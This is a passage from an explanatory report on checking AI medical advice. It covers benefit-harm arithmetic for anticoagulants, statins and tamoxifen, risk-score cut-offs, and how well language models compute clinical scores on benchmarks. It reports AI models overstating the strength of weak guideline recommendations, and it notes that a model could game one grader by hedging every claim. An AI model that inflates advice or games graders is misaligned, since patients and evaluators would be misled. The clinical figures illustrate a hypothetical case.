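Maida and colleagues' experts faulted two thirds of the responses to weak recommendations, while Zhang and Chen's judge found strength inflation in about one claim in 25. The rates probably differ mainly because of their denominators. Only cautious advice leaves much room for inflation, but Zhang and Chen divided by all claims with a genuine quotation, including thresholds, drug effects and strong recommendations. If one in ten of those claims came from a cautiously worded passage, the 293 inflated claims would amount to about 42% of the claims from such passages.

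The models also worked under different conditions. Zhang and Chen gave their models the guideline text and required them to copy from it, which makes it harder for a model to change "may be considered" to "should". GPT-5 received only the patient's case and a general question.

The two studies also used different standards. Maida and colleagues' experts compared a whole response with the panel's grades for strength and evidence, while Zhang and Chen's judge compared one sentence with one quotation and was not given the grade. If a panel wrote "should" on the basis of very low certainty evidence, the judge would accept a claim that repeated "should", but the experts might not. If the model's quotation left out "may be considered", the judge had no cautious wording to compare with the claim.

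Maida and colleagues' test is the closer match for a question like the 67-year-old man's, where the recommendation is less than strong and the user supplies no guideline. However, it covers only one model and 15 weak recommendations in another field of medicine, and neither figure is a general rate of how often AI medical advice overstates the strength of a guideline's recommendation.

### Advice that is too timid

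If the man also has diabetes, his score is 2 and anticoagulation is a class 1 recommendation, so "You could consider apixaban" is two levels too weak. Such hedging may not be the safe choice. Among 1,000 patients with a stroke risk of 2% a year, 20 would have a stroke each year without treatment, and anticoagulants prevent about two thirds of strokes. If doctors treated 880 of these patients, as Griebenow and colleagues' respondents said they would after a strong recommendation, they would prevent about 12 strokes a year. If they treated 464, as after a weak recommendation, they would prevent about six. This rough calculation leaves out bleeding and assumes that doctors would act on their stated intentions.

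Tests of AI answers pay much less attention to this error. None of Zhang and Chen's four types of shortfall covers a claim that is weaker than its quotation, so a model could avoid strength inflation entirely by putting "may" in every sentence. Maida and colleagues' definition of suitable wording covers both directions, but they discuss only overselling. In their counts, three of the 34 responses to strong recommendations with high- or moderate-quality evidence failed on wording. Firm language would have been right in all three cases, so some of those responses may have been too cautious.

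## Can "benefits outweigh risks" be calculated?

When American cardiologists put a treatment in class 2a, they have judged that its benefit clearly exceeds its risk, but the grade doesn't show how they weighed the two. Sentence B makes the same comparison: "The benefits of anticoagulation outweigh the bleeding risk." A checker could try to calculate the balance itself by weighting the possible outcomes and adding them up. Researchers call this a benefit-harm analysis and have applied it to drugs such as tamoxifen, aspirin and statins.

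### The treatment threshold

In the simplest case, a doctor suspects one disease, has one treatment available and no further test to order, and must decide whether to treat. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard solution, which comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Their method gives each of four situations a utility, a number for how good that situation is. The utilities in the table are made up, on a scale where 100 is full health.

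| | Patient has the disease | Patient doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | U1 = 85 | U2 = 95 |
| Not treated | U3 = 40 | U4 = 100 |

The benefit of treatment, B, is what a patient with the disease gains from it: U1 − U3 = 45. The harm, H, is what a patient without the disease loses by it: U4 − U2 = 5. If p is the probability of disease, the average results of the two choices are:

treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

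don't treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Setting these equal and collecting terms gives:

p × B = (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

Here the treatment threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 45), or 10%. When the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of disease is above 10%. At 10%, both choices average 94, while at 20%, treating averages 93 and not treating averages 88. Just above the threshold, about nine in ten treated patients don't have the disease, so a checker can't fault the advice merely because most of them didn't need the drug.

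The 67-year-old man's case is different, because his diagnosis is certain and the open question is whether he will have a stroke. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that using the stroke both as the "disease" in p and as an outcome in the utilities would count it twice. For prevention they derive another rule. Treatment is worthwhile when the untreated risk of the bad outcome exceeds this threshold:

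threshold = relative weight of the harm × risk of harm from treatment ÷ relative risk reduction

The relative risk reduction is the fraction of bad outcomes that the treatment prevents. For anticoagulants and stroke, it is about two thirds. Suppose an anticoagulant caused one serious harm a year in every 1,000 patients, and a patient considered that harm as bad as a stroke. The threshold would be 0.1% ÷ 2/3, or 0.15% a year. If the patient considered the harm twice as bad as a stroke, the threshold would be 0.3%.

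### Adding up many outcomes

Most treatments change the risk of several outcomes. A benefit-harm analysis calculates a contribution for each one and adds them up:

contribution = weight × baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

The baseline risk is the chance of the outcome without treatment. The relative risk is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. A relative risk of 0.75 means 25% fewer events, so that outcome adds to the total, while 1.12 means 12% more events, so it subtracts from the total. If the total is above zero, the benefits outweigh the harms at the weights given to the outcomes.

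Over a long period, some patients die of other causes before the drug can help or harm them. *Aspirin for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease and Cancer* allows for this with the following formula:

events per 1,000 people in ten years = 1,000 × I ÷ (I + M) × (1 − e^(−10 × (I + M)))

In the formula, I is the yearly event rate and M is the yearly death rate. For treated patients, I is multiplied by the relative risk. With an event rate of 1%, a death rate of 2% and a relative risk of 0.75, the formula gives 86 events per 1,000 people over 10 years without treatment and 66 with it. The drug therefore prevents about 21 events, calculated from the unrounded figures. Ignoring deaths would raise that to 23. The correction grows with age because older people have higher death rates.

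All these inputs are uncertain. To account for this, a computer draws each input at random from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of totals above zero is the probability of net benefit.

*A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment* (Puhan, Singh and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 16 methods for weighing benefits against harms. Only four gave a margin of error for the combined result, and nine explicitly allowed for patients' preferences. None accounted for how benefits and harms occur together in the same patients.

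### Tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer

Tamoxifen lowers the risk of breast cancer but raises the risk of cancer of the womb lining, stroke, and blood clots in the legs and lungs. In the Breast Cancer Prevention Trial, it cut invasive breast cancer by 49% among women at raised risk. The US National Cancer Institute then held a workshop on how to advise women about the drug. Gail and colleagues used the available evidence to compare its benefits and harms in *Weighing the risks and benefits of tamoxifen treatment for preventing breast cancer* (1999).

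They first estimated how many of each event to expect among 10,000 untreated women over five years, by age and race, using disease registries, observational studies and the placebo groups of trials. They then used the prevention trial to estimate the same numbers for women taking tamoxifen, and applied three weights.

| Weight | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Invasive breast cancer, cancer of the womb lining, stroke, clot in the lung, hip fracture |
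| 0.5 | In situ breast cancer (which has not spread into surrounding tissue), clot in a deep vein |
| 0 | Other fractures, cataracts |

Puhan and colleagues calculate the net benefit for a 45-year-old woman who has a uterus and a 4% risk of invasive breast cancer over five years. Among 10,000 such women, tamoxifen would prevent 299 breast cancers of both kinds and cause 59 serious harms. The weighted net benefit is 196 events, lower than the plain difference of 240 because the half weights reduce the benefits more than the harms.

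For her, the benefits outweigh the risks across a wide range of weights. The average harm would have to be about five times as bad as the average breast cancer prevented (299 ÷ 59) for the two to balance. But for a black woman in her fifties with the same 4% risk of breast cancer, the weighted total is negative. The risks of stroke, clots and womb cancer from tamoxifen rise with age and differ between black and white women. A checker that used only the risk of breast cancer would reach the same verdict for both women.

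### Statins and a disputed threshold

In 2018 a team at the University of Zurich applied Gail's method to statins, which prevent heart attacks and strokes, in people aged 40 to 75 who had never had cardiovascular disease. Guidelines at the time generally recommended statins for them once their ten-year risk reached 7.5% to 10%. Milo Puhan, who led the work, says in the University of Zurich's *Statins Overprescribed for Primary Prevention* that those thresholds "aren't based on any systematic studies".

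PACE-CME's *For primary prevention, statins provide net benefits* (2018) summarises the inputs. The benefit was fewer fatal and non-fatal cardiovascular events. The harms were muscle disease, liver and kidney problems, cataracts, bleeding strokes, type 2 diabetes, cancer, nausea or headache, and stopping treatment because of side effects. The effect estimates came from trials and selected observational studies.

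The weights came from *Should statin guidelines consider patient preferences?* (Yebyo, Aschmann and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 220 people in Ethiopia and Switzerland. Each person saw 13 sets of four outcomes and picked the most and least worrying outcome in each set.

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severe stroke | 1.00 |
| Severe heart attack | 0.91 |
| Cancer | 0.85 |
| Moderate heart attack | 0.66 |
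| Type 2 diabetes | 0.47 |
| Liver injury | 0.43 |
| Acute kidney failure | 0.24 |
| Muscle disease | 0.23 |
| Stopping treatment because of side effects | 0.09 |
| Nausea or headache | 0.06 |

With these inputs, the ten-year risk at which statins gave a net benefit was well above the guidelines' thresholds.

| | Aged 40 to 44 | Aged 70 to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 14% | 21% |
| Women | 17% | 22% |

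Puhan estimated that these thresholds could halve the number of people advised to take a statin. The thresholds rise with age because older people have more of the conditions that statins can make more common, such as diabetes, and are more likely to die of something else before the drug helps them. The balance of benefits and harms also varied by statin and was best for atorvastatin.

Yebyo, Zappacosta and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to 186 countries in *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention* and explained the cut-off for "net benefit". They ran each calculation 100,000 times and required more benefit than harm in at least 60% of the runs. Below 40% they called the result net harm, and between 40% and 60% they called it neither. So when a 42-year-old man has a 12% risk and the threshold is 14%, that alone doesn't show that a statin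 would do him more harm than good.

The 2018 result drew immediate criticism. In an editorial, Richman and Ross questioned the long list of harms, which came from a then unpublished analysis by the same team. The American guidelines had largely dismissed several of these harms, and each added harm raises the threshold. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to modelling study looking at benefits and harms of statins*, Kausik Ray, a professor at Imperial College London, objected that the model added up dissimilar side effects. An upset stomach or a rash goes away when the patient stops the drug, and few of the listed side effects are permanent or life-threatening. Ray also thought observational data made the estimates worse, and saw no reason to change practice.

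The weights partly address the point about unlike side effects, because it takes about 17 cases of nausea or headache to equal one severe stroke. But the survey measured how consistently people ranked one outcome as more worrying than another. Using the results as multipliers assumes that about two cases of diabetes are as bad as one severe stroke, which respondents were never asked to judge.

The observational data explain only part of the gap. When Yebyo and colleagues repeated the 2020 analysis with harm estimates from trials alone, the thresholds for most countries fell from 14–20% to 11–16% for men and from 19–24% to 15–19.5% for women, but remained above 10%.

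The list of harms now looks like the weaker part of the analysis. Ray said in 2018 that only a detailed reanalysis by the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which holds the individual data from large statin trials, could validate the model. In February 2026 the collaboration published a reanalysis of side effects, *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues), which covered 19 double-blind trials with 123,940 participants. Besides the known effects on muscles and diabetes, the researchers tested 66 other outcomes that product labels list as possible side effects. Only four were more common with statins: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine, and swelling.

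Nausea was not among the four, and there was no sign of an increase in hepatitis or liver failure. Earlier work by the collaboration had found no effect on cancer. Removing these harms from the 2018 model would lower its thresholds, but a new calculation would be needed to know by how much. Diabetes would still count, and it is both common and fairly heavily weighted. *Associations between statins and adverse events in primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, a separate review, found that the harms were mild and the benefits generally outweighed them.

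Anyone who uses the 2018 thresholds from a published table therefore relies on a decision about which harms are real. A checker that uses such a table should list the harms the table includes, so that a reader who knows the 2026 results can see which ones to question.

### The sum for sentence B

For anticoagulants there is a short version of the calculation, called the net clinical benefit. Singer, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *The net clinical benefit of warfarin anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation*, defined it as follows:

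net clinical benefit = strokes prevented − 1.5 × bleeds inside the skull caused

Both are yearly rates, and "strokes prevented" includes clots that lodge elsewhere in the body. The weight of 1.5 reflects the judgment that a bleed inside the skull does more damage than a stroke from a clot. Singer and colleagues followed 13,559 patients, some of them on warfarin, for more than 66,000 patient-years in total. The net clinical benefit was 0.68 events a year per 100 patients overall and 2.48 for patients who had already had a stroke. It was essentially zero for those who scored 0 or 1 on CHADS2, an older and coarser risk score. The pattern was the same with a weight of 1 or 2. The man in the example would score 0, because CHADS2 gives no point for age before 75.

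A checker needs three numbers to apply the formula to him. It can use two thirds for the fraction of strokes prevented. *A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke* estimates that warfarin causes 0.07 bleeds inside the skull per 100 patients a year, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.15. That estimate is for patients with atrial fibrillation in general, and apixaban probably causes fewer of these bleeds.

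The hardest number to find is his risk of stroke without treatment. A Swedish study by Friberg and colleagues put it below 0.7% a year for patients with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 1, according to The Hospitalist's *CHA2DS2-VASc score has drawbacks*. The American College of Cardiology's *Stroke Risk for Atrial Fibrillation Patients With a CHA2DS2-VASc Score of 1-2* (2015) reports a rate of 2.75% a year from a Taiwanese study of 12,935 untreated men with the same score. The rate was highest, at 3.5%, in men whose single point came from age, as his does.

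The table uses the Swedish and Taiwanese figures and a value between them. All results are per 100 patients a year.

| Stroke risk without treatment | Strokes prevented | Net benefit, weight 1 | Net benefit, weight 1.5 | Net benefit, weight 2 | Weight at which the sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| 1.5% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 14 |
| 2.75% | 1.83 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 26 |

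Sentence B looks safe on this formula. Even at the lowest stroke risk, a bleed inside the skull would have to be nearly seven times as bad as a stroke to cancel warfarin's benefit. If warfarin caused 0.15 such bleeds, the top of the margin of error, a bleed would still have to be three times as bad.

That conflicts with Singer and colleagues' result of roughly zero for low-risk patients. At a stroke risk of 0.7% a year, the formula gives zero only if warfarin causes about 0.31 bleeds inside the skull per 100 patients a year, more than four times the figure in the table. Both calculations use the same formula, so the difference must come from the inputs. Their low-risk patients may have had a stroke risk below 0.7% a year, more bleeds on warfarin, or both.

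### Adding the missing bleeds

The formula leaves out most of the bleeding that sentence B refers to. *Net clinical benefit of oral anticoagulants in Asian patients with atrial fibrillation* notes that earlier calculations of this kind counted only strokes and bleeds inside the skull, although major bleeding elsewhere also harms patients and puts many of them in hospital.

The seven extra major bleeds a year per 1,000 patients in the trials of device-detected atrial fibrillation give a rough figure for the rest. That is 0.7 per 100, and taking away the 0.07 inside the skull leaves 0.63. The calculation then becomes:

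net benefit = strokes prevented − 1.5 × 0.07 − v × 0.63

Here v is how bad a major bleed outside the skull is compared with a stroke. At the Swedish stroke risk of 0.7%, the drug prevents 0.47 strokes, and the total is zero when v is about 0.57. So the benefits outweigh the bleeding risk only for a man who thinks such a bleed is less than about 0.57 times as bad as a stroke. At the Taiwanese risk of 2.75%, the benefits outweigh the bleeding risk unless he thinks such a bleed is at least 2.7 times as bad as a stroke.

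Adding one outcome moved sentence B from safe to doubtful at the lower stroke risk. The calculation still omits other outcomes, such as minor bleeds and the daily burden of taking tablets. It also doesn't account for how long the effects of each event last. *Estimating the Stroke Risk Threshold for Initiating Non-Vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulation* accounts for duration by simulating patients over 20 years and adding up quality-adjusted life years, in which a year with a disability counts for less than a year in good health.

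### Three verdicts

A checker doesn't have to choose a single weight. It can take a range of weights that reasonable people might hold and see whether the sign of the total changes within it. There are three possible verdicts:

- True under all plausible weights: the total is positive throughout the range.
- False under all plausible weights: the total is negative throughout the range.
- Dependent on weights: the total is positive for some weights and negative for others.

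The test takes only two calculations, one with every weight at the end of its range that most favours treatment and one with every weight at the opposite end. Two are enough because the total changes linearly with each weight, so its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the ranges.

Suppose a major bleed outside the skull is anywhere from one fifth as bad as a stroke to equally bad. Dividing the weighted harm by two thirds, as in the prevention threshold, gives the stroke risks at which the risk-benefit judgment changes.

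| Stroke risk without treatment | Verdict on sentence B |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.35% a year | False under all plausible weights |
| About 0.35% to 1.1% a year | Dependent on weights |
| Above about 1.1% a year | True under all plausible weights |

The upper boundary is close to published treatment thresholds. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that anticoagulants probably benefit patients whose stroke risk is above 1% a year. *The Dilemma of Use of Anticoagulation in Patients With Heart Failure* cites an analysis by Eckman and colleagues that put the threshold for the newer drugs as low as 0.9%. The match is partly luck, because it depends on the range chosen for v. Also varying the weight of a bleed inside the skull, from 1 to 2, would widen the middle band by only about 0.1 percentage points.

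Sentence B is therefore true under all plausible weights if the man's stroke risk is similar to that of the Taiwanese patients, but dependent on weights if his risk is nearer the top of the Swedish estimate. A useful checker would report both results and explain that they differ because of a factual question, his stroke risk. Reporting only "dependent on weights" would wrongly suggest that asking him about his values could settle the whole question.

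The middle verdict can cover many patients. Yebyo, Günthard and colleagues (2025), in *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular events in people with HIV*, estimated the effects of statins from the records of North American patients and put the threshold for net benefit at a ten-year risk of 13.8%. Changing the weight of cardiovascular disease gave thresholds from 11.6% to 54.0%, and changing the weights of the harms gave thresholds from 5.0% to more than 30%. The claim that "the benefits of a statin outweigh the harms" was false for someone with a 3% risk under every weighting they reported, but for someone with a 15% risk it depended on the weights.

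Ranges that wide partly reflect what the researchers chose to test. If a checker accepts any weight, it can classify almost every treatment as dependent on weights, because a person could care only about avoiding nausea. Someone has to decide which weights are plausible before the checker runs, and that decision is a value judgment.

### Trial patients and false precision

The calculation for sentence B also takes its drug effects from patients unlike the man. According to *Warfarin and atrial fibrillation*, patients in the main trials with no previous stroke had 4.6 strokes a year per 100 people on placebo, and warfarin cut that by 59%, or 2.7 strokes. A checker that applied the 2.7 to his case would be assuming that the drug prevents almost four times as many strokes as people like him had in the Swedish study. The relative reduction is safer to use than the absolute one. Djulbegovic and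 colleagues assume that most treatments have roughly the same relative effect at different levels of risk, but that assumption has not been tested for the newer anticoagulants at his level of risk.

The bleeding figure is just as uncertain. If apixaban caused half as many major bleeds in him as anticoagulants did in the patients with implanted devices, with the figure for bleeds inside the skull unchanged, the upper boundary in the verdict table would fall from 1.1% to about 0.6% a year. Sentence B would then be true under all plausible weights at both the Swedish and Taiwanese stroke risks.

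A result such as "net benefit 0.36 per 100 patients a year" therefore looks far more exact than it is. In earlier studies of patients with a score of 1, stroke rates ranged from 0.6% to more than 2% a year, according to MDedge. Some of that spread comes from how researchers identify strokes in hospital databases, so larger studies don't reduce that part of it. A review summarised in the NHS's *Wide Variation in Reported Rates of Stroke Across Cohorts of Patients* concluded that the variation calls into question using scores of 1 and 2 as treatment thresholds, and that guidelines should better reflect the uncertainty.

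Simulation reduces false precision only if the ranges it draws from reflect how uncertain the inputs are. A program that drew the man's stroke risk from the Taiwanese study's margin of error alone would never sample a value near 0.7%, and could report a 99% probability of net benefit. To avoid this, the checker should use the spread between studies as the range, and test each disputed input separately as well as drawing them all at random.

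### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

A language model could do part of this work by finding the stroke rates, drug effects and harms in the literature, but there is evidence against relying on it to weigh them without an explicit calculation. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes, and told them how bad a missed case was compared with a false alarm. Under the treatment threshold, a model should label more patients "high" when missed cases are made worse, and fewer when false alarms are. Across the four models and three ways of wording the comparison, the labels shifted correctly in both directions in only two of the 12 combinations.

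The models identified at-risk patients about as well as standard statistical methods did, so their weakness was in turning risks and costs into a decision. All four are older open-weight models, and current ones may do better. But once the inputs are written down, an ordinary program can do the calculation exactly and print each stroke rate, bleed rate and weight next to its source. A cardiologist who disagreed with the verdict on sentence B could change one number and run the program again.

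## Can a risk score and its cut-off decide the matter?

Most doctors work out a risk score and compare it with a cut-off that a guideline panel has already chosen, instead of weighting and adding up the possible strokes and bleeds for each patient. This suits an automated checker, because "start treatment" becomes "the score is X, the cut-off is Y, and X is at or above Y", and a program can test each part of that claim, using five checks in all.

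| Check | Question | The 67-year-old man |
|---|---|---|
| Right score | Did the panel write its cut-off for this score, in this version? | CHA2DS2-VASc for the American guideline, the version without sex for the European one |
| Right inputs | Do the facts entered match the patient? | Age 67, male, no other risk factor on record |
| Right arithmetic | Does the total follow from the inputs? | 1 |
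| Current cut-off | Does the line come from the edition now in force? | The 2023 American and 2024 European guidelines |
| Right action | What does the panel advise at this score? | Anticoagulation is "reasonable", which is weaker than "should" |

The method does not help with sentence D, because the American guideline does not tie ablation to a score.

### Working out sentence C by hand

Sentence C gives the man's CHA2DS2-VASc score as 1.

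| Risk factor | Points available | This man |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 0 |
| Age | 1 from 65 to 74, 2 from 75 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier stroke | 2 | 0 |
| Blood vessel disease | 1 | 0 |
| Female sex | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 1 |

The score is easy to add up, but five of the six zeros depend on a diagnosis being absent from his record. A normal blood sugar test last month is good evidence that he doesn't have diabetes, but a record with no blood sugar test isn't, so a checker should report which of these the zero is based on.

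It should also compare the answer line by line, because a model that omitted the point for age and wrongly added one for blood vessel disease would still get a total of 1.

### The same score, different advice

A score of 1 can lead to different advice. The table applies the American and European rules to four patients with atrial fibrillation.

| Patient | CHA2DS2-VASc | American advice on anticoagulation | European score, without sex | European advice |
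|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 67 | 1 | Reasonable | 1 | Should be considered |
| Woman of 67 | 2 | Reasonable | 1 | Should be considered |
| Woman of 60 | 1 | No recommendation to treat | 0 | No recommendation to treat |
| Man of 67 with diabetes | 2 | Recommended | 2 | Recommended |

The 67-year-old man and the 60-year-old woman both score 1 on the older version, but only he reaches the American cut-off, which is one point higher for women. The European version has one cut-off for everyone. Each of these four patients would get an equally strong recommendation under either system.

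A checker can go wrong by applying one guideline's cut-off to the other's score. The 67-year-old woman scores 2 on the American version, and the European guideline recommends anticoagulation at 2 or above. A checker that combined the two would accept "You should start apixaban" for her, although both guidelines give her the same weaker grade as the man.

A correct score can also lead to the wrong action. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who scores 6 on CHA2DS2-VASc and 3 on HAS-BLED, a score for bleeding risk. The 3 does not by itself rule out anticoagulation, because the American guideline advises against using a bleeding score alone to decide who gets the drug. Bleeding scores are meant to help find causes of bleeding that a doctor can treat.

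### How well do models compute scores?

Most of the evidence comes from MedCalc-Bench, a 2024 collection of patient notes, each paired with a question such as "What is the patient's HAS-BLED score?" The set described in *Medmarks* (2026) has 20 questions for each of 55 calculators. Answers from calculators that add up points must match the reference answer exactly, while answers from those that apply a formula can be up to 5% off.

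In early tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered only 50.9% of the questions correctly, even with a worked example to follow. But many of the reference answers were wrong. Scripts had produced them from inputs that GPT-4 had extracted from the notes.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of a Google model recompute each answer from the note alone. They kept an answer only if the results from at least four copies matched or nearly matched. On this basis, they estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 reference answers are wrong or give a score that can't be computed from the note.

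Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases. The recomputed answers matched the physicians' in 37 cases, and the original answers did in 10. Because the sample came from the most disputed cases, it doesn't give the overall error rate. When Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones.

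The comparison with the physicians was lenient because, for totals below 20, it counted a score as matching if it was within one point. A score of 2 would have counted as a match for the 67-year-old man, although it would move him from "reasonable" to "recommended".

The calculators behind the reference answers had faults too. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code for all 55 and fixed more than 20 errors. Because of a misspelt variable name, patients with liver disease got no points for it. The code for a pneumonia score had the line for one blood test in the wrong place. A few of the errors were outdated formulas rather than bugs.

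Krohn-Grimberghe also gave models the formula or points table for each question, much as a doctor would have it on screen. The score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, then rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Its successor, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a quarter of the questions. Much of the earlier difficulty therefore came from recalling formulas, which a checker never needs to do.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking then solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong in its best open-book run. Together, the two models solved 94.7% of the questions, or 97.4% if faulty and ambiguous questions don't count as failures. Neither figure is a single model's score, because GPT-5.2 did not attempt the other 902 questions.

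A correct final answer can hide mistakes that cancel out. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge mark the formula, the inputs, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, and they required all four to be right. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that drop may come from stricter marking of the arithmetic, which replaced the 5% tolerance with a much smaller one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models, but a checker can still use the method.

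### Letting a program do the sum

Recent systems give the arithmetic to ordinary code. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for each calculator and wrote a program to apply them, while a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, extracted the inputs from the notes. Together they got 86.73% of the answers right on the corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, compared with 14% when Qwen3-8B answered directly. Zhong and colleagues cite a similar score, 86.24%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it could run its own code.

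Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 came from the inputs and 66 from the programs. In one case, the small model did not infer high cholesterol from the patient's use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, so the patient's HEART score, which doctors use for chest pain, came out as 4 instead of 5. Both scores fall in the middle risk band, so the patient's category would not have changed. The same one-point error would have moved a patient whose correct score was 4 into the low-risk band.

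Another error came from code that searched for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word, and converted the dose of the wrong steroid. The code would make the same mistake every time, but a programmer who found the bug could fix it for every later patient.

Qwen3-8B extracted 97.47% of individual inputs correctly, but one wrong input can make a score wrong, and the 55 calculators need about six inputs each (328 in total).

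These tests name the calculator in the question, but a patient who asks "Should I take a blood thinner?" does not, so a checker has to choose the score itself. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 118 tasks in which the model must choose suitable calculators and find the patient's data in a hospital database. The best of 23 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, chose 66.66% of the required calculators and got 33.92% of the numerical results right. Most models rarely used the programming tool available to them. GPT-5 called it about once every 17 tasks.

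Zhao and colleagues found a similar drop. Their best system computed 80.15% of scores correctly when a case needed one named calculator, but 59.53% when it needed several and the question stated only a clinical goal. Accuracy also fell as the number of inputs rose, from 68.91% for calculators with up to three inputs to 42.81% for those with more than seven. CHA2DS2-VASc has seven inputs, so it belongs to the middle group, where accuracy was 53.98%.

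The table shows which of these results are still useful.

| Test | System | Correct | How to read it now | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench, original answers | GPT-4 | 50.9% | Superseded: old model, faulty answers | Krohn-Grimberghe |
| MedCalc-Bench, original answers | Four leading models, February 2026 | 62.5% to 69.4% | Superseded: 16 to 23 points too low | Ye and colleagues |
| Corrected version, no formula supplied | Best models on a Stanford leaderboard | 34.8% | Superseded as a guide to checkers, which can look formulas up | Krohn-Grimberghe |
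| Corrected version, formula supplied | GLM-4.7 | 85.5% | Useful, but from 275 questions | Krohn-Grimberghe |
| Corrected version, with generated programs | GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-8B | 86.73% | The most recent result, from October 2026 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Several scores, none named | A system built on gpt-oss-120b | 59.53% | A harder task, without the strongest models | Zhao and colleagues |
| Vague request and a hospital database | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.92% | A harder task, with models from 2025 | Zhu and colleagues |

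For sentence C, a checker could avoid most of these problems because the score used in the answer is known, and a programmer can write and test the CHA2DS2-VASc calculation once. The main remaining risk is an incorrect input.

### What does a cut-off prove?

If all five checks succeed, they establish that the patient has reached the cut-off at which a panel advises treatment. The panel had to weigh benefits against harms to set that cut-off, so whether it is in the right place is a separate question.

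The treatment threshold formula quantifies that weighing. If benefit and harm balance at the cut-off, a cut-off of 10% implies a benefit nine times the harm, and one of 7.5% implies a benefit about 12 times the harm. A patient who considers unnecessary treatment worse than the panel did would need a higher cut-off.

The 2025 American blood pressure guideline lowered its risk cut-off from 10% to 7.5%, but it also changed the equations used to calculate the risk, so the lower cut-off doesn't by itself show that the panel had become more willing to treat.

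The American Heart Association published the new equations, called PREVENT, in 2023. They cover people aged 30 to 79 and include kidney function but not race. The estimate used for blood pressure includes heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes, while the older Pooled Cohort Equations left heart failure out. PREVENT also tends to give lower estimates than the older equations for the same outcome. A 10% risk on the old equations therefore can't be compared directly with a 7.5% risk on the new ones.

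For many people with mildly raised blood pressure, the 7.5% risk cut-off determines only when drug treatment starts. It applies to people with readings from 130/80 to just under 140/90 who do not have cardiovascular disease, diabetes or kidney disease. Those with a risk score of 7.5% or higher start a drug straight away. Those with a lower score first try changing their lifestyle for three to six months, then start a drug if their blood pressure is still 130/80 or higher.

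The 2026 American cholesterol guideline also adopted PREVENT, but it uses the estimate that covers heart attacks and strokes and leaves out heart failure. Its risk categories changed along with the equations.

| Ten-year risk category | 2018 guideline, older equations | 2026 guideline, PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5% | Below 3% |
| Borderline | 5% to under 7.5% | 3% to under 5% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to under 20% | 5% to under 10% |
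| High | 20% or more | 10% or more |

A woman might have a risk of 8% on the older equations and 4.5% on PREVENT. The 2018 guideline would put her at intermediate risk and the 2026 guideline at borderline risk, although her health is the same. A checker that compared her PREVENT result with the 2018 categories would call her low risk. It also has to confirm which PREVENT estimate an answer uses, since the same person gets one percentage for blood pressure decisions and another for cholesterol decisions.

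### Patients near the line

When the man with atrial fibrillation turns 75, his score will rise by a point and the American advice will change from "reasonable" to "recommended", although his risk of stroke will be almost the same as it was the day before. The advice changes abruptly because the score can only rise in whole points.

Percentages change more smoothly, but their inputs vary. Blood pressure differs between visits, so a person's PREVENT risk could be 7.6% one week and 7.3% the next. That difference is too small to make treatment correct in the first week and incorrect in the second.

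Risk factors outside the equation can also move someone past the cut-off. FRAX estimates a person's chance of breaking a bone within ten years. The British osteoporosis guideline by Gregson and colleagues advises raising its result by 30% for someone who has fallen at least twice in the past year. That would raise an estimate of 16% to 20.8%, above a cut-off of 20%. The guideline also calls for clinical judgment when a patient has risks that FRAX does not include.

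FRAX has no entry for type 2 diabetes, so one adjustment the guideline suggests is answering "yes" to the question about rheumatoid arthritis instead. A checker that compares inputs with the medical record would find no rheumatoid arthritis there and report an error, even though the doctor had followed the guideline.

A checker can handle doubtful inputs by rerunning the score with other plausible values. The doubt matters only if the advice changes, and the checker should then say which input changed it. For the man with atrial fibrillation, that input could be diabetes or high blood pressure, and a simple test could show whether he has the condition.

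### Does a predicted 10% mean 10%?

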